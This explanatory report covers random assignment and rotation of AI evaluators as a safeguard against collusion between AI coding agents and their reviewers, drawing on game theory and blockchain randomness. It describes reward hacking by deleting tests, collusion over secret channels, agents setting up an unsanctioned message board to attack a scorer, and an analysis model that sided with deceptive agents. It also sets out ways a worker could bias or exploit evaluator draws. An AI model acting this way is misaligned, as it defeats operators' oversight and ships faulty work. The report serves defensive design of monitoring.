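# Random assignment and rotation of AI evaluators as a safeguard against collusion

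## Why AI evaluators might collude with the AI agents they check

An AI agent here is a program built around a large language model that carries out a task over many steps with little human direction. When one agent checks another's work, the two may collude to let bad work pass. Random assignment and rotation are two safeguards against this. Random assignment means that the system's operator chooses the evaluator for each piece of work at random, so neither agent can predict or influence the pairing. Rotation means that the operator limits how long, or how often, the same two agents work together. Both ideas come from human institutions. Courts draw jurors at random, and many countries require listed companies to change their auditor after a set number of years.

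### A running example

A software company might use AI coding agents, the workers, to write changes to its code. Each worker submits its change as a pull request, a proposal that somebody must approve before the change joins the main codebase. The company also runs a pool of ten AI evaluators. An evaluator reviews each pull request and accepts the change, rejects it or flags it for a human.

Most changes are sound, but occasionally a worker deletes the test that exposes a bug instead of fixing the bug, and the company relies on the evaluator to notice. The worker's score rises with every change that merges. The evaluator may also benefit from approving the change if the company scores evaluators by how many changes they approve, or if the evaluator will submit its own code next week and would gain from a lenient review in return.

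Anthropic uses its own Claude models both to write code and to review it. According to Anthropic's *When AI builds itself*, Claude wrote more than 80% of the code that the company merged as of May 2026, and an automated Claude reviewer checks proposed changes for bugs and security flaws before they merge. Anthropic's *Bringing Code Review to Claude Code* describes a team of agents that reviews nearly every pull request at the company. Automated review is still useful because people cannot read code as fast as Claude can write it, and in a retrospective analysis Anthropic found that automated review of every change would have caught roughly a third of the bugs behind past incidents on its claude.ai service.

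### What counts as collusion

Idowu, Almasoud and Alfahid (2026), in *Mapping Human Anti-collusion Mechanisms to Multi-agent AI Systems*, take their definition from economics: several actors depart together from the rules that bind them, to gain an advantage at somebody else's expense. Nakamura, Kumar and colleagues (2026), in *COLOSSEUM*, a framework for auditing groups of AI agents, put a number on the expense. Let F be the objective that the designer of the system intended. A group of at least two agents that can coordinate their choices is "Δ-collusive" if

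F(outcome under normal operation) − F(outcome given the group's choices) ≥ Δ,

where Δ is some positive amount and everyone outside the group behaves as in a baseline case. For the software company, F might be the number of sound changes merged minus the number of faulty ones.

The inequality measures only damage. A worker and an evaluator that happen to share a blind spot would satisfy it just as well as a pair that had agreed to collude, so the definition relies on the word "coordinate" to separate the two cases. For the software company, collusion means that the worker and evaluator jointly depart from the rules the company gave them, in a way that harms the company. Read strictly, "jointly" excludes a shared blind spot. Shared blind spots still belong in this discussion because the company sees the same faulty change in its codebase either way and may not be able to tell how it got there.

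### Explicit agreements, tacit agreements and shared dispositions

In an explicit side agreement, the two agents exchange messages to settle what each will do. A worker might leave a comment in its code offering to approve the evaluator's next change if the evaluator approves this one. Agents can also exchange messages outside official channels. Nakamura and colleagues gave agents a secret channel and found that most models showed some tendency to collude over it unprompted, though agents often planned a collusive move in text and then did not make it. Random assignment and rotation can both affect an explicit agreement, because it binds particular agents and the operator decides which agents meet.

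Two agents can reach a tacit side agreement without either making an offer. Firms can keep prices high by watching and matching each other's moves, and two coding agents that review each other could similarly pass each other's work for as long as the other does the same. Rewards alone can also teach agents to pass each other's work. *PROVE* (Luo, Fu and colleagues, 2026) describes agents that come to accept each other's work unchecked, with no intent to deceive, because the feedback favours acceptance whenever the work is right, which it usually is.

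How well random assignment and rotation work against a tacit agreement depends on what the agents have learned. If an evaluator is lenient towards one worker because that worker has been lenient in return, separating them removes the reason. If it has learned that checking brings no benefit, it will treat the next worker the same way. This happened in the experiments in *Sticky Collusion* (Cahyono, 2026), where agents kept accepting unverified work after a newcomer had replaced their partner.

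AI models can share a disposition without communicating or having interacted before. Ten evaluators that are copies of one model will tend to miss the same faults, and if the worker is also a copy, those may be the faults it tends to commit. *The Specification as Quality Gate* (2026) cites findings that suggest this, including a study of test generation in which the errors in checks written by language models clustered tightly while human errors scattered. But none of the papers it cites counted the failures shared by a model that writes and another that reviews its work with no other information.

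Comparisons between reviewers that share the agent's model and reviewers that don't are also hard to interpret. *When Does a Second Model Help?* (2026) had every reviewer read the same 30 pieces of work, all from a single model, and acknowledges that this design cannot separate a reviewer's independence from other traits such as its capability. An outside model that catches more errors may do so because it is a better reviewer, not because it is independent.

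If copies of a model share a disposition, replacing one copy with another does not protect against it, whether the replacement is random or on a schedule. Random assignment can help only if the pool contains evaluators that differ from one another, and the benefit then comes from that variety. The random draw only determines how often a faulty change reaches an evaluator that can detect the fault.

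### What a side agreement needs

Collusion between particular agents requires some organisation. Idowu and colleagues list several conditions for stable collusion, including a small set of actors who meet repeatedly and can observe each other, clear gains for all of them, a way to detect cheating within the group, and a credible punishment for it. A closed pool of ten evaluators that reads the same workers' code every day already meets the condition of small numbers.

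For a worker with a faulty change to get through, this comes down to four needs:

- It has to find a willing partner, an evaluator that will pass the change instead of rejecting it or reporting the offer.
- The two have to settle terms: which changes the evaluator will pass, and what it gets in return.
- Each has to see whether the other kept the terms.
- Each has to be able to punish a breach, most simply by refusing further favours.

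Random assignment makes it harder for a worker to find an evaluator willing to collude, because the worker must commit to a faulty change before it knows which evaluator will review it. If evaluators also rotate, the two agents will soon stop working together, so they have few future favours to withhold if one of them breaks the deal.

Random assignment and rotation both have limits. If only one of the ten evaluators would take the deal, random assignment cuts the worker's chance of getting a willing partner from certainty to one in ten, but if all ten would take it, the draw makes no difference. The worker also doesn't need to find a particular partner if any evaluator can recognise the terms, such as a marker in the code with an agreed meaning. Rotation removes only the punishment that the betrayed partner could carry out itself. Other agents might still punish on its behalf, even if the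 original pair never meet again. Economists call this community enforcement.

Random assignment and rotation do little to stop colluding agents from checking whether the other side kept the deal. The worker sees the verdict on its own pull request, and if the evaluator's name is attached, it can tell whether that evaluator did as agreed. Hiding the name is a separate measure. Idowu and colleagues suggest using pseudonyms that change over time and delaying or aggregating feedback, so that agents cannot easily check on one another.

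### Which outputs, which evaluator, and for how long

An operator can vary three separate things, and it is easy to run them together under the heading of "random checks".

A company can randomize which outputs get reviewed. Suppose it reviews a random fifth of its pull requests but always sends a given worker's code to the same evaluator. The worker knows which evaluator would review a particular change but can't tell whether the change will be reviewed. That uncertainty may well deter a worker acting alone. It does little against a worker that is colluding with its evaluator, because the collusion covers every review, and reviewing all of the pull requests would not change that.

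A company can also randomize who reviews each change, which is random assignment in the strict sense. The company may review every change, but the worker doesn't know who the reviewer will be.

The last factor is how long a pair stays together. Rotation limits this, and it doesn't have to be random. The company could publish a calendar on which evaluator A reads a worker's code in January and evaluator B reads it in February, but a worker that is colluding with B could then hold back its faulty change until February. Drawing an evaluator at random for each pull request also breaks up pairs, but the same pair will still meet again from time to time, and often if the pool is small. A fixed schedule can prevent a pair from meeting again for a set period, but it is predictable. Drawing at random while excluding recent partners keeps some of the unpredictability and still delays repeat pairings.

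Idowu and colleagues place randomised audits under monitoring, the random shuffling of participants under the design of the agent population, and rotation under governance. Separating these measures also matters when interpreting evidence, because an experiment that sends inspectors to randomly chosen sites shows whether the prospect of inspection changes behaviour, but may not show whether the choice of inspector made a difference.

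### AI reviewing AI in 2026

The software company example would have been hypothetical a few years ago. GitHub is the largest host of shared code, and its *60 million Copilot code reviews and counting* reports that Copilot now does more than one in five code reviews on the site and that over 12,000 organisations run it automatically on every pull request. AI's share of reviews is higher for code that AI agents wrote. *These Aren't the Reviews You're Looking For* (Duma, Wróblewski and colleagues, 2026) examined 33,596 pull requests by AI agents in fairly popular open-source projects and found that only 38.6% received any review. AI alone reviewed 58.8% of the reviewed pull requests, humans alone reviewed 10.1%, and both reviewed the rest.

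People are still involved, however. Help Net Security's *Small teams are the heaviest users of AI coding agents* (2026) reports that Maliha Noushin Raida and Daqing Hou of the Rochester Institute of Technology sorted 25,264 agent-written pull requests from May to July 2025. They found that a single developer did both the reviewing and the fixing in 78.9% of them. The two counts probably conflict less than they seem to, because a developer who reads an agent's code, edits a few lines and merges it may not leave a formal review.

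AI reviewers in open-source projects also don't seem to approve changes automatically. In *From Industry Claims to Empirical Reality* (2026), 45.2% of pull requests reviewed only by AI were merged, compared with 68.4% of those reviewed only by humans. That gap is weak evidence about how strict AI reviewers are, though, because maintainers may leave the changes they care least about to a bot.

The other reason for concern is that agents have found ways to communicate when their operator meant to prevent it. In July 2026 OpenAI ran tens of thousands of agents on ExploitGym, a set of hacking tasks, intending to isolate them fully from one another. *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026), by METR, an organisation that evaluates AI systems, describes what happened. All the agents installed software through the same package repository, and some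 noticed traces of others in its cache. One agent set up a message board there. Within a few hours more than 50 agents had joined it, and by 13 July roughly 1,200 had sent over 70,000 messages and files. About 700 took part in an attack on Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets, apparently mainly to learn how the automated scorer for their tasks worked.

All of this contact was between agents under test. They targeted the scorer and never worked with it, so the incident is not an example of a worker colluding with an evaluator. It is still relevant to how hard a side agreement is to make, because the agents found partners, handed out assignments and developed conventions such as HOLD and VETO for managing shared work, all over a channel that nobody had meant to provide. A company that picks its evaluators at random and assumes that workers cannot compare notes on which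 evaluators are lenient is relying on the kind of isolation that failed at OpenAI.

METR also saw something close to a shared disposition in its own work. The transcripts were far too long for its investigators to read, so they delegated much of the analysis to GPT-5.6 Sol, an OpenAI model that also accounted for about 5% of the agents in the attack. Sol often adopted the viewpoint of the agent whose transcript it was reading. One agent had used stolen credentials to open a malicious pull request with an innocuous description, and Sol's account did not make clear that this was deceptive. METR noticed no outright lying but could not rule it out. When the investigators asked another analysis agent about the case, it replied that the first account may have overstated the concern, because the other agents on the message board had approved the change.

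## How evaluators are drawn and rotated

A worker that can edit its code after the random draw, or find out which evaluators are reading it, can undo much of the protection the draw gives the software company. The procedure below follows one pull request through the company's pool of ten evaluators. It combines techniques that different research groups have used or proposed separately.

### From submission to verdict

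The company first decides which evaluators are eligible, and it may want to rule out copies of the worker's own model. *The Bystander Effect in Multi-Agent Reasoning* (2026), a study of how language models reason in groups, always took the judge from a different model family than the model it judged. Excluding evaluators makes the draw easier to predict, though. If six of the ten evaluators run on the worker's model, only four remain, and the worker can guess its reviewer correctly one time in four instead of one in ten.

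The worker then commits to its output by submitting the finished code. The company stores a hash of the code, a short fingerprint that changes if anybody alters a single character, and only then draws an evaluator.

The company also needs a rule for revisions. If every edit led to a new draw, a worker could make a trivial edit after each rejection until it drew a lenient evaluator. If one evaluator in ten were lenient, five draws would give the worker a 41% chance of reaching one. Sending revisions back to the evaluator that rejected the first version prevents this, but the same two agents may then meet several times over one change.

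Next the company removes the worker's name from the pull request and the evaluator's name from the verdict. But Idowu and colleagues warn that agents without a direct channel may still coordinate through timing, the order of their actions or subtle patterns in their outputs. For instance, a coding agent could identify itself through its choice of variable names.

The evaluator should reach its verdict before it learns whose work it is judging, and *Who Verifies the Benchmark?* (2026) proposes a way for outsiders to check this. A language model acting as judge combines its score with a secret random number and publishes a hash of the two. The model under test then reveals its identity, and the judge publishes the score and the secret number. If the judge changed its score in between, the hash will not match. The proposal follows a pilot study with only a few questions.

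If the company draws a panel, it has to combine the verdicts. *Towards a Risk Assessment of Malicious Skill Files in Coding Agents* (2026) used three small models from three families and took the majority verdict. Under that rule, a colluding worker needs two of the three evaluators to cooperate. If any evaluator can block a change, the worker needs all three, but a single overcautious evaluator can then hold up sound code. The judges in that project also had to quote evidence, and in early runs one of them made up the quotes for most of the attacks it reported as successful.

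Models on a varied panel may still make the same errors. *Where Cyber Agents Struggle* (2026) used a panel of five models, two of them from OpenAI, and cautions that querying judges separately does not make their judgments statistically independent.

Finally, the company logs the pairing and adjusts the odds for later draws, for example by barring the pair from meeting again for a week. Idowu and colleagues recommend logging the messages between agents with timestamps and routing decisions, so that investigators can reconstruct what happened. The agents shouldn't be able to read this log, because a worker could learn from it which evaluators had approved weak changes. Idowu and colleagues also want the team that tunes agents for performance to have no control over the thresholds for detecting collusion. For the same reason, that team shouldn't control the draw.

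### What changes when an evaluator rotates

When a company changes its human auditor, the new one has different memories and habits and owes no favours. The operator of an AI evaluator can change its memory, habits and obligations separately, so "rotation" can mean several different measures.

| What the operator replaces | What this removes | What it leaves in place |
|---|---|---|
| The instance (a fresh copy of the same model) | The current conversation | Saved memory, the prompt, the model's habits |
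| The memory | Notes on past workers and favours owed | The prompt, the model's habits, the worker's own memory |
| The prompt | The old instructions and review criteria | The model's habits, and saved memory unless the operator clears it |
| The model | Habits and blind spots peculiar to that model | Blind spots that its successor shares, and any memory that the successor inherits |
| The provider | Habits that come from one developer's training methods | Blind spots common to models from different developers |

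Replacing the evaluator instance is the easiest change, but it may achieve nothing. If the evaluators keep notes in a shared file, a new copy can read them and continue where its predecessor stopped. Clearing the evaluator's memory does not clear the worker's, so the worker may remember the terms of a side agreement and offer them again. Cahyono found that a new partner does not necessarily restore checking.

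These changes don't affect the company's scoring rule. If evaluators earn credit for approvals, a replacement from another provider has the same incentive to approve.

The operator also has to decide when two evaluators count as different. Idowu and colleagues describe a developer who clears a sanctioned model's record by slightly changing its parameters and deploying it as "Model A.1". A limit on repeat pairings has the same loophole if the operator identifies evaluators only by name.

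### What researchers have proposed for AI agents

Idowu and colleagues give the fullest list of such measures for AI agents, which they derive from human institutions. Regulatory agencies rotate their staff because an official who deals with one industry for years may come to see things as the industry does, which political scientists call cognitive capture. Operators of AI systems could similarly rotate model versions, interaction partners or the set-up of the oversight system, retrain agents on fresh data, or move them between pools of tasks. They could also replace the overseers from time to time to keep them from specialising in the forms of collusion they already know.

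One proposal is to change agents' pseudonyms, which would make stable partnerships harder to form. Another is for the operator to keep adding new agents, retiring weak ones and shuffling the rest between groups, ideally with a mix of architectures, training procedures and providers. Newcomers that haven't learned a group's collusive habits might disrupt them.

These measures can conflict. Idowu and colleagues note that restricting communication may make it harder for an agent to report collusion. Pseudonyms raise a similar problem, because an evaluator reporting a worker's offer can give only a temporary name, so the operator must keep a private list linking these names to agents.

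Idowu and colleagues describe their paper as mainly conceptual and did not test these proposals. As evidence for variety, they cite a study by Keppo and colleagues in which having more agents and more diverse algorithms reduced collusion among language-model agents. That study was about pricing, so it offers little evidence on whether rotating evaluators would improve how work is checked.

### Drawing an evaluator that nobody can predict or choose

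If everyone trusts the company's server, it can simply draw an evaluator by generating a random number after the worker submits its code. The draw is harder when several organisations share the pool, or when the agents might be able to influence the server. Cryptography offers two main tools for these cases.

In a commit-and-reveal scheme, each participant picks a secret random number and publishes its hash. Once all the hashes are public, the participants publish the numbers, and anyone can check each number against its hash. A fixed formula combines the numbers and picks the evaluator. As long as one participant chose at random and kept its number secret until the others had committed, nobody could have predicted the result.

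The last participant to reveal its number can bias the draw, because it has seen all the other numbers and can work out who the evaluator will be. If it dislikes that evaluator, it can refuse to publish its own number. If the others then continue without it, the participant has chosen between two draws. *Commit-Reveal²* (2025) proposes randomising the order of the reveals. The company could also treat a missing number from the worker's side as a withdrawal of the pull request, so that the worker gains nothing by refusing.

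The other tool is a verifiable random function, which lets one party make a draw and prove that it didn't choose the result. *SoK of Used Cryptography in Blockchain* (2019), a survey, describes it as three algorithms:

- Key generation produces a secret key SK and a public verification key VK.
- Evaluation takes SK and a message M, and produces a random-looking output O and a proof π.
- Verification uses VK to check that O really is the output for M.

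The company could publish the verification key VK in advance and use the hash of each pull request as the input M, with the output O determining the evaluator. The worker can't predict O without the secret key, and the company can't substitute an output it prefers. However, a worker that obtained the secret key could add blank lines to its code until O selected a friendly evaluator. The company would prevent this by including in M a public random value that is released only after the code is submitted.

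### Secret selection in Algorand

Blockchains have used draws like these for years. A blockchain is a shared record of transactions that many computers maintain without a central operator, and it needs a way to decide who approves each new batch, or block. Its designers must assume someone will try to bribe or attack the approvers. *Algorand* (Chen and Micali, 2016) deals with three ways this could happen.

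The simplest method would derive each draw from the contents of the previous block. Chen and Micali point out that a participant could then alter one payment in that block to get a different draw. This would let an attacker with a thousandth of the money in the system ensure that every leader (a user chosen to propose the next block) was malicious. Algorand therefore draws from a separate number, the seed, which its designers constructed so that participants can't influence it.

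This warning may apply to *PoCQ* (2026), a scheme in which many computers train a machine-learning model together and check each other's contributions. *PoCQ* uses the hash of the previous block to assign the checkers and claims that participants cannot influence who audits them. This holds only if nobody can try different versions of the block before publishing it.

A public seed could also let an attacker identify the approvers in advance and corrupt them before they act. In Algorand, each user privately applies a verifiable random function to the seed with their own secret key. *Homomorphic Sortition* (2022) explains that a user is selected if their output meets a set threshold, and that nobody else knows until that user publishes the proof. The leader publishes the proof together with the proposed block, so an attacker learns the leader's identity too late to change the block.

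But the approvers need several rounds of messages to agree, and their first message reveals who they are, so Algorand replaces them at every step with a new random set. Members don't know who will replace them, and they pass on no private information. *Formal Modeling and Verification of the Algorand Consensus Protocol in CADP* (2025) describes the same arrangement. The security guarantee also requires that honest users hold two-thirds of the money.

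Successive committees drawn from millions of users will rarely share a member, but if the software company draws three of its ten evaluators and then draws three again, the two panels will share at least one member 71% of the time. Private self-selection also makes the size of a panel uncertain. If each of ten evaluators selects itself with probability 0.3, no one is selected for about 3% of pull requests.

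Algorand weights its committee draw by the money each user holds. *Deterministic Bounds in Committee Selection* (2024) notes that a user therefore gains no seats by splitting a holding between several identities. A pool that gives every AI instance an equal chance lacks this protection, so whoever starts more copies will get more of the reviews.

### Committee shuffling in Ethereum

Ethereum, another blockchain, divides time into epochs of 32 12-second slots. In each slot, one participant, called a validator, proposes a block and committees of other validators vote on it, so the proposer resembles the worker and the committees resemble evaluators. According to eth2book.info's *Part 2*, the protocol forms committees by shuffling the full list of validators and cutting it into consecutive slices. eth2book.info's *One Page Annotated Spec* explains that the protocol reshuffles every epoch and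 that each committee votes in exactly one slot per epoch. ethos.dev's *The Beacon Chain Ethereum 2.0 explainer you need to read first* gives a minimum committee size of 128 and puts an attacker's chance of controlling two-thirds of a committee at less than one in a trillion.

The randomness comes from a running value called RANDAO. Each proposer signs the number of the current epoch with its secret key, and the protocol mixes a hash of the signature into the value. Only one signature is valid, so a proposer can't try different signatures to get a value it prefers. But it can withhold its block and leave the value unchanged.

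The last proposer in an epoch can therefore choose between two results, at the cost of the reward for its block. A participant that controls the last k slots can choose among 2ᵏ results. *RANDAO-based RNG* (2024) notes that the value determines committees as well as proposers, so the choice also affects who will vote.

*Optimal RANDAO Manipulation in Ethereum* (Alpturer and Weinberg, 2024) calculates how much an attacker could gain. An attacker with 5% of the stake (the money validators lock up to take part) can win at most 5.048% of the slots, and one with 20% can win at most 20.68%. These small gains assume that every block is worth the same. *RANDAO Manipulation in the Presence of MEV* (Alpturer, Hope and Weinberg, 2026) lets rewards vary. An attacker with 35% of the stake gained less than 6% over honest behaviour when all blocks paid equally, but about 14% when a run of five blocks earned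 a large bonus. The size of that bonus is illustrative rather than estimated from data.

The problem would be more serious for the software company. In Ethereum, an attacker controls the last slot only occasionally. If the worker's side always revealed last in the company's draw and could withhold its contribution without penalty, its chance of getting the one willing evaluator in ten would rise from 10% to 19%. If it controlled the last two contributions, the chance would be 34%.

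Ethereum hasn't eliminated the weakness. Alpturer and colleagues find that longer epochs reduce the gain and that penalties for missing the final slots can make honest behaviour essentially the best strategy. *Forking the RANDAO*, a post that accompanies a paper by Nagy, Tapolcai and colleagues, lists several short-term fixes and concludes that none removes the bias entirely. A verifiable random function, which aryaethn proposes in *EIP-7998*, wouldn't help by itself, because the last proposer could still withhold the output. A commenter on the proposal raised this objection and added that Ethereum's signatures already work as such a function. *Unpredictable RANDAO* suggests that a committee should produce each contribution jointly, so that a single proposer no longer decides whether to reveal it.

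Ethereum also announces its draws in advance. Validators learn their duties one to two epochs ahead (roughly 6 to 13 minutes) because they need time to prepare. *Fulu -- The Beacon Chain*, the specification for a recent Ethereum upgrade, requires the chain to store the list of proposers for the current and next epochs. Oshitani and Drake (2025), in *EIP-7917*, argued for this partly because some services need to know who will propose next. They treat secret selection as a possible future addition. In code review, even a few minutes' notice would let a worker time its faulty changes to reach a colluding reviewer, so the company should draw the reviewer only after the change is submitted.

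### Fixed schedules, uniform draws and pair caps

A uniform draw gives each of the ten evaluators the same one-in-ten chance in every draw. Excluding recent partners makes the draw easier to predict. If the company excludes the last three, the worker's chance of guessing its evaluator rises to one in seven. If the company excludes the last nine, only one evaluator is left and the draw becomes a fixed schedule.

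A fixed schedule spreads the work more evenly than a uniform draw. With a uniform draw and 100 pull requests a day, each of the ten evaluators handles ten on average, but on a typical day the busiest will get about 15 and the least busy about five. *PoCQ* evens out the load by assigning the least busy checkers first. In the company's case, though, a worker that could see the queues would have a good idea of which evaluator was next. Shuffling all ten evaluators across each batch of ten pull requests also equalises the load, provided that the workers submit the whole batch before the shuffle.

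The main argument for a draw with pair caps is that it can send more work to experts than a uniform draw. Suppose three of the ten evaluators are good at reviewing payment code. A uniform draw sends only 30% of payment changes to one of them. If the company instead caps each evaluator's chance at one in three, it can send every payment change to an expert, but the worker then knows its reviewer will be one of those three. With a cap of one in five, 60% of payment changes go to the experts and the other 40% go to the rest of the pool. Scientific conferences face the same trade-off with thousands of papers and use optimisation software to find the best assignment under a cap.

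How much expertise is lost through rotation also depends on what the company replaces. A fresh copy of the same model reviews payment code as well as the old copy did, except that it lacks what the old copy had learned about this codebase. The company could pass that knowledge on in written notes, but if evaluators write the notes themselves, they can also use them to pass on the terms of a side agreement.

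## Theory of a single review: what an unpredictable evaluator changes

A random draw deters a worker only if the risk of meeting an honest evaluator outweighs the gain from cheating. Suppose the software company expands its pool to 20 evaluators, and four of them are accomplices that will pass a worker's faulty change. The company draws one evaluator after the worker has submitted its code. The worker gains G if the faulty change merges and loses L if an honest evaluator catches it, while honest work counts as zero. If p is the chance of drawing an accomplice, cheating pays on average only if

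pG > (1 − p)L.

Here p is 20%, so the gain has to be more than four times the loss. The company can deter the worker by keeping p below L/(G + L), either with fewer accomplices in the pool or with a higher penalty. Avenhaus (2004), in *Applications of Inspection Games*, derives the same condition for arms control, where a state weighs the gain from a secret violation against the sanctions it would face if caught.

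If the company trains an AI worker on its record of merged and rejected changes, G and L are differences in reward rather than sums of money. If the worker plans ahead, L might be the prospect of the company replacing it. A worker that neither learns from rejections nor anticipates them won't respond to L, so the draw only reduces how often its faulty changes get through.

### Panels and false alarms

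The company can lower p by drawing three evaluators for each change. There are 1,140 possible panels of three from a pool of 20. Four of these consist entirely of accomplices, and another 96 contain exactly two. If the majority decides, the worker succeeds with 100 of the 1,140 panels, or 8.8%. If a single flag blocks the change, the worker succeeds with only four, or 0.35%. Cheating is worthwhile under the single-flag rule only if G is more than 284 times L, compared with about ten times under majority rule.

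These figures assume that honest evaluators never miss a fault. If each independently misses 30% of faults, the majority panel loses nearly all of its advantage over a single evaluator, because one accomplice and one honest mistake make a majority.

| Rule | Faulty change passes if honest evaluators miss nothing | Faulty change passes if they miss 30% of faults | Sound change blocked if they wrongly flag 5% |
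|---|---|---|---|
| One evaluator | 20% | 44% | 5% |
| Three, majority decides | 8.8% | 41% | 0.7% |
| Three, any flag blocks | 0.35% | 8% | 14% |

The last column shows the drawback of the single-flag rule, calculated for panels with no accomplices. Out of 1,000 sound changes, a single evaluator would wrongly block 50, a majority panel about seven and a single-flag panel about 143. Someone has to review those 143 again, and if humans do it, the company may lose much of the time it hoped to save.

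False alarms also weaken deterrence. When Avenhaus includes them in his arms-control model, the inspector needs a higher detection rate to keep the state honest, because even honest behaviour carries some risk of punishment.

The last two columns of the table assume that evaluators make their mistakes independently, so they don't apply to a panel with a shared disposition.

### Seeing the draw early and trying again

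If the worker learns the result of the draw before it acts, it can submit a faulty change when the evaluator is an accomplice and sound code otherwise. It then gains pG per review on average and never risks L, so even a very large penalty won't deter it. The draw still limits cheating to one review in five, unless the worker can hold back a faulty change until an accomplice is drawn.

Partial knowledge also helps the worker. Suppose it learns that its evaluator is one of five, and that three of those five are accomplices. Its chance of success rises from 20% to 60%, and cheating is worthwhile once G exceeds two-thirds of L. The p in the condition is the worker's estimate when it commits to the code, so the company has to consider everything the worker could know by then.

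The protection also fails if the worker can retry without penalty, because L is then zero and cheating has a positive expected gain at any p above zero. With a 20% chance each time, at least one of ten attempts succeeds with probability 1 − 0.8¹⁰, or 89%. A rule against sending the worker back to an evaluator that has rejected its code raises this to 96%, because every rejection removes an honest evaluator from the pool. The company can prevent these retries within one pull request by returning the revised change to the evaluator that rejected it, but the worker can put the same fault into a new pull request.

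Retries are much less of a problem if every failure is penalized. With a 20% chance of success per attempt, the worker fails four times on average before it succeeds, so it gains from cheating only if G exceeds 4L, the same condition as for a single attempt. The company could count every rejection against the worker's record, although this would also penalize honest workers for false alarms.

### The inspection game

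In the calculations above, only the worker makes a choice. Game theorists have also studied what happens when the inspector chooses how often to check. *Inspection Games* (Avenhaus, von Stengel and Zamir, 1995) traces this work to arms-control problems of the 1960s.

Avenhaus illustrates the basic game with ticket checks on public transport in Munich. A passenger either pays the fare f or travels without a ticket and risks a fine b. Each check costs the transport operator e, which is less than the fine. If the operator checked everybody, everybody would pay and the checks would waste money. If it stopped checking, nobody would pay, and checking would become worthwhile again. If either side acts predictably, the other side's best response gives the first a reason to change.

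The game therefore has only a mixed-strategy equilibrium, in which both sides randomise and neither can do better by changing its probabilities. The operator checks a fraction f/b of passengers, and a fraction e/b travel without a ticket. With a fare of €3, a fine of €60 and a cost of €1.50 per check, the operator checks 5% of passengers and 2.5% dodge the fare. At a 5% checking rate the expected fine equals the fare, so passengers gain nothing on average by dodging. With 2.5% of passengers dodging, the fines just cover the cost of the checks.

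Munich's real checking rate roughly matched this formula. But in 1997 the city treasurer complained that the inspectors brought in only about half of what they cost. Avenhaus attributes this partly to habitual fare dodgers, who most needed checking but often recognised the inspectors before they could check anyone.

An inspector with a limited number of checks also has to randomise their timing. *Recursive Inspection Games* (von Stengel, 2014) studies an inspector that must spread a few inspections over a longer period while the other side keeps count of them. Suppose the company can afford one expert audit in two days, and the worker's penalty if caught equals its gain from cheating undetected. If the worker knows which day the audit will happen, it will cheat on the other day. Von Stengel's formula gives a one-in-three chance of an audit on the first day, so that the worker does equally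 well, on average, by cheating on the first day or by waiting. A fair coin would make waiting more attractive, because a worker that has seen an audit on the first day can cheat safely on the second.

Drawing an honest evaluator from the company's pool corresponds to an inspection, and drawing an accomplice corresponds to none. The company can't set the probability of an inspection as a transport operator can, because it doesn't know which evaluators are accomplices. But it can set how often a more trusted and more expensive reviewer, such as a human, also checks a change.

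### Why a public commitment helps

Von Stengel shows that an inspector can be better off announcing its checking rate, and being bound by it, than keeping the rate secret. For a made-up example using his formulas, suppose a trusted check costs the company 1, a fault that the check catches costs another 9 in rework, and a fault that slips through costs 100. The worker gains 1 from a fault that slips through and loses 3 from one that the check catches.

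If the company decides whether to check each change as it comes, in equilibrium it checks 25% of changes and the worker cheats on about 1.1%. The company's average cost is 1.10 per change. If the company instead commits publicly to checking the same 25%, the worker stops cheating and the average cost falls to 0.25, which is the cost of the checks.

The difference comes from the company's temptation to save money. If it expected no cheating, it would skip the checks, and the worker would anticipate this and cheat. Some cheating therefore has to remain for the checks to be worth their cost. Once the company has committed to checking regardless, the worker can't expect the checks to stop. At exactly 25% the worker is indifferent between honesty and cheating, but the company can make honesty the better choice by checking very slightly more often.

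But the worker has to believe the announcement. Von Stengel imagines a "roulette wheel" that triggers an inspection with a probability the other side can verify. The company would publish the probability but keep the result of each spin secret until the worker had submitted its code. Avenhaus finds that commitment also helps when checks cause false alarms. Without it, his model has no equilibrium in which the state always complies, but an inspector can restore full compliance by credibly announcing how strict its checks will be.

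### When the supervisor can be bribed

The inspection game assumes a loyal inspector. In *Hierarchies and Bureaucracies*, Tirole (1985) asks what happens when a supervisor can side with the person they supervise. In his main example, a worker makes parts, an engineer tests a sample of them and reports the number of faults, and the firm can't observe quality directly.

If the firm can see every payment, it can give the engineer a fixed salary, which leaves the engineer no reason to lie, and pay the worker according to the engineer's reports. This stops working once the worker can secretly reward the engineer, because the two can hide faults and share the money that the worker would have lost for a bad report. In this extreme case the reports are useless, and Tirole concludes that the firm wouldn't even hire an engineer. The reports regain some value if the firm later observes an outcome that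 reflects quality, because it can then tie the engineer's pay to that outcome. The software company could similarly count bugs that surface after a merge against the evaluator that approved the change.

Tirole points out that the hidden rewards are usually favours rather than cash, because cash is easier to use as evidence. For example, defence contractors hire officials they have dealt with, and workers avoid causing trouble for a foreman who covers for them. He suggests making supervisors switch agents fairly often, since such favours usually depend on a continuing relationship.

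The effect of hiding which evaluator is drawn depends on when the worker and evaluator collude. *Two Types of Collusion in a Model of Hierarchical Agency* (Bac and Kucuksenel, 2006) extends Tirole's model to distinguish two cases. The agent can pay the supervisor beforehand not to look, or pay afterwards for a false report of the findings. A worker that doesn't know who its evaluator will be can't arrange the first kind of deal with that evaluator in particular. It may still arrange the second kind if the two can communicate once the evaluator has the code.

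### Hiding what the evaluator stands to lose

Ortner and Chassang (2018), in *Making Corruption Harder*, propose a defence that can work even after a monitor and the people it monitors have met. The employer randomises how much each monitor has to lose from taking a bribe. It tells each monitor its own figure but hides that figure from the people being monitored, so someone offering a bribe doesn't know how much to offer.

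For example, suppose a crime is worth 10 to an offender and prosecution would cost the offender 20. The monitor can suppress the evidence, but the employer discovers half of all false reports and fires the monitor responsible. A monitor who earns 20 therefore expects to lose 10 by lying, and will refuse any bribe below 10. A bribe above 10 would cost the offender more than the crime is worth, so a wage of 20 deters the crime. If every monitor earned less than 20, the offender could bribe any of them for less than 10 and still profit.

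Now suppose the employer secretly pays half of the monitors 20 and the other half nothing. The offender can offer just over 10, which every monitor will accept, but that uses up the whole gain. Or it can offer almost nothing, which only the unpaid monitors will accept, and face a 50% chance of a prosecution that costs 20. On average, that also cancels the gain of 10. The crime is unprofitable either way, and the average wage has fallen from 20 to 10. Ortner and Chassang's optimal spread of wages would lower it further, to about 6.

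This is the deterrence condition again, except that p now rises with the size of the bribe and G is the offender's gain minus the bribe.

The savings are less certain if monitors already differ in ways the offender can't see, such as how much they dislike lying. Ortner and Chassang show that random wages can then help the offender, depending on how this reluctance to lie is distributed among monitors. If the number of monitors rises with the level of reluctance, a fixed wage deters more crime than random wages for the same budget. An employer would rarely know the distribution in advance.

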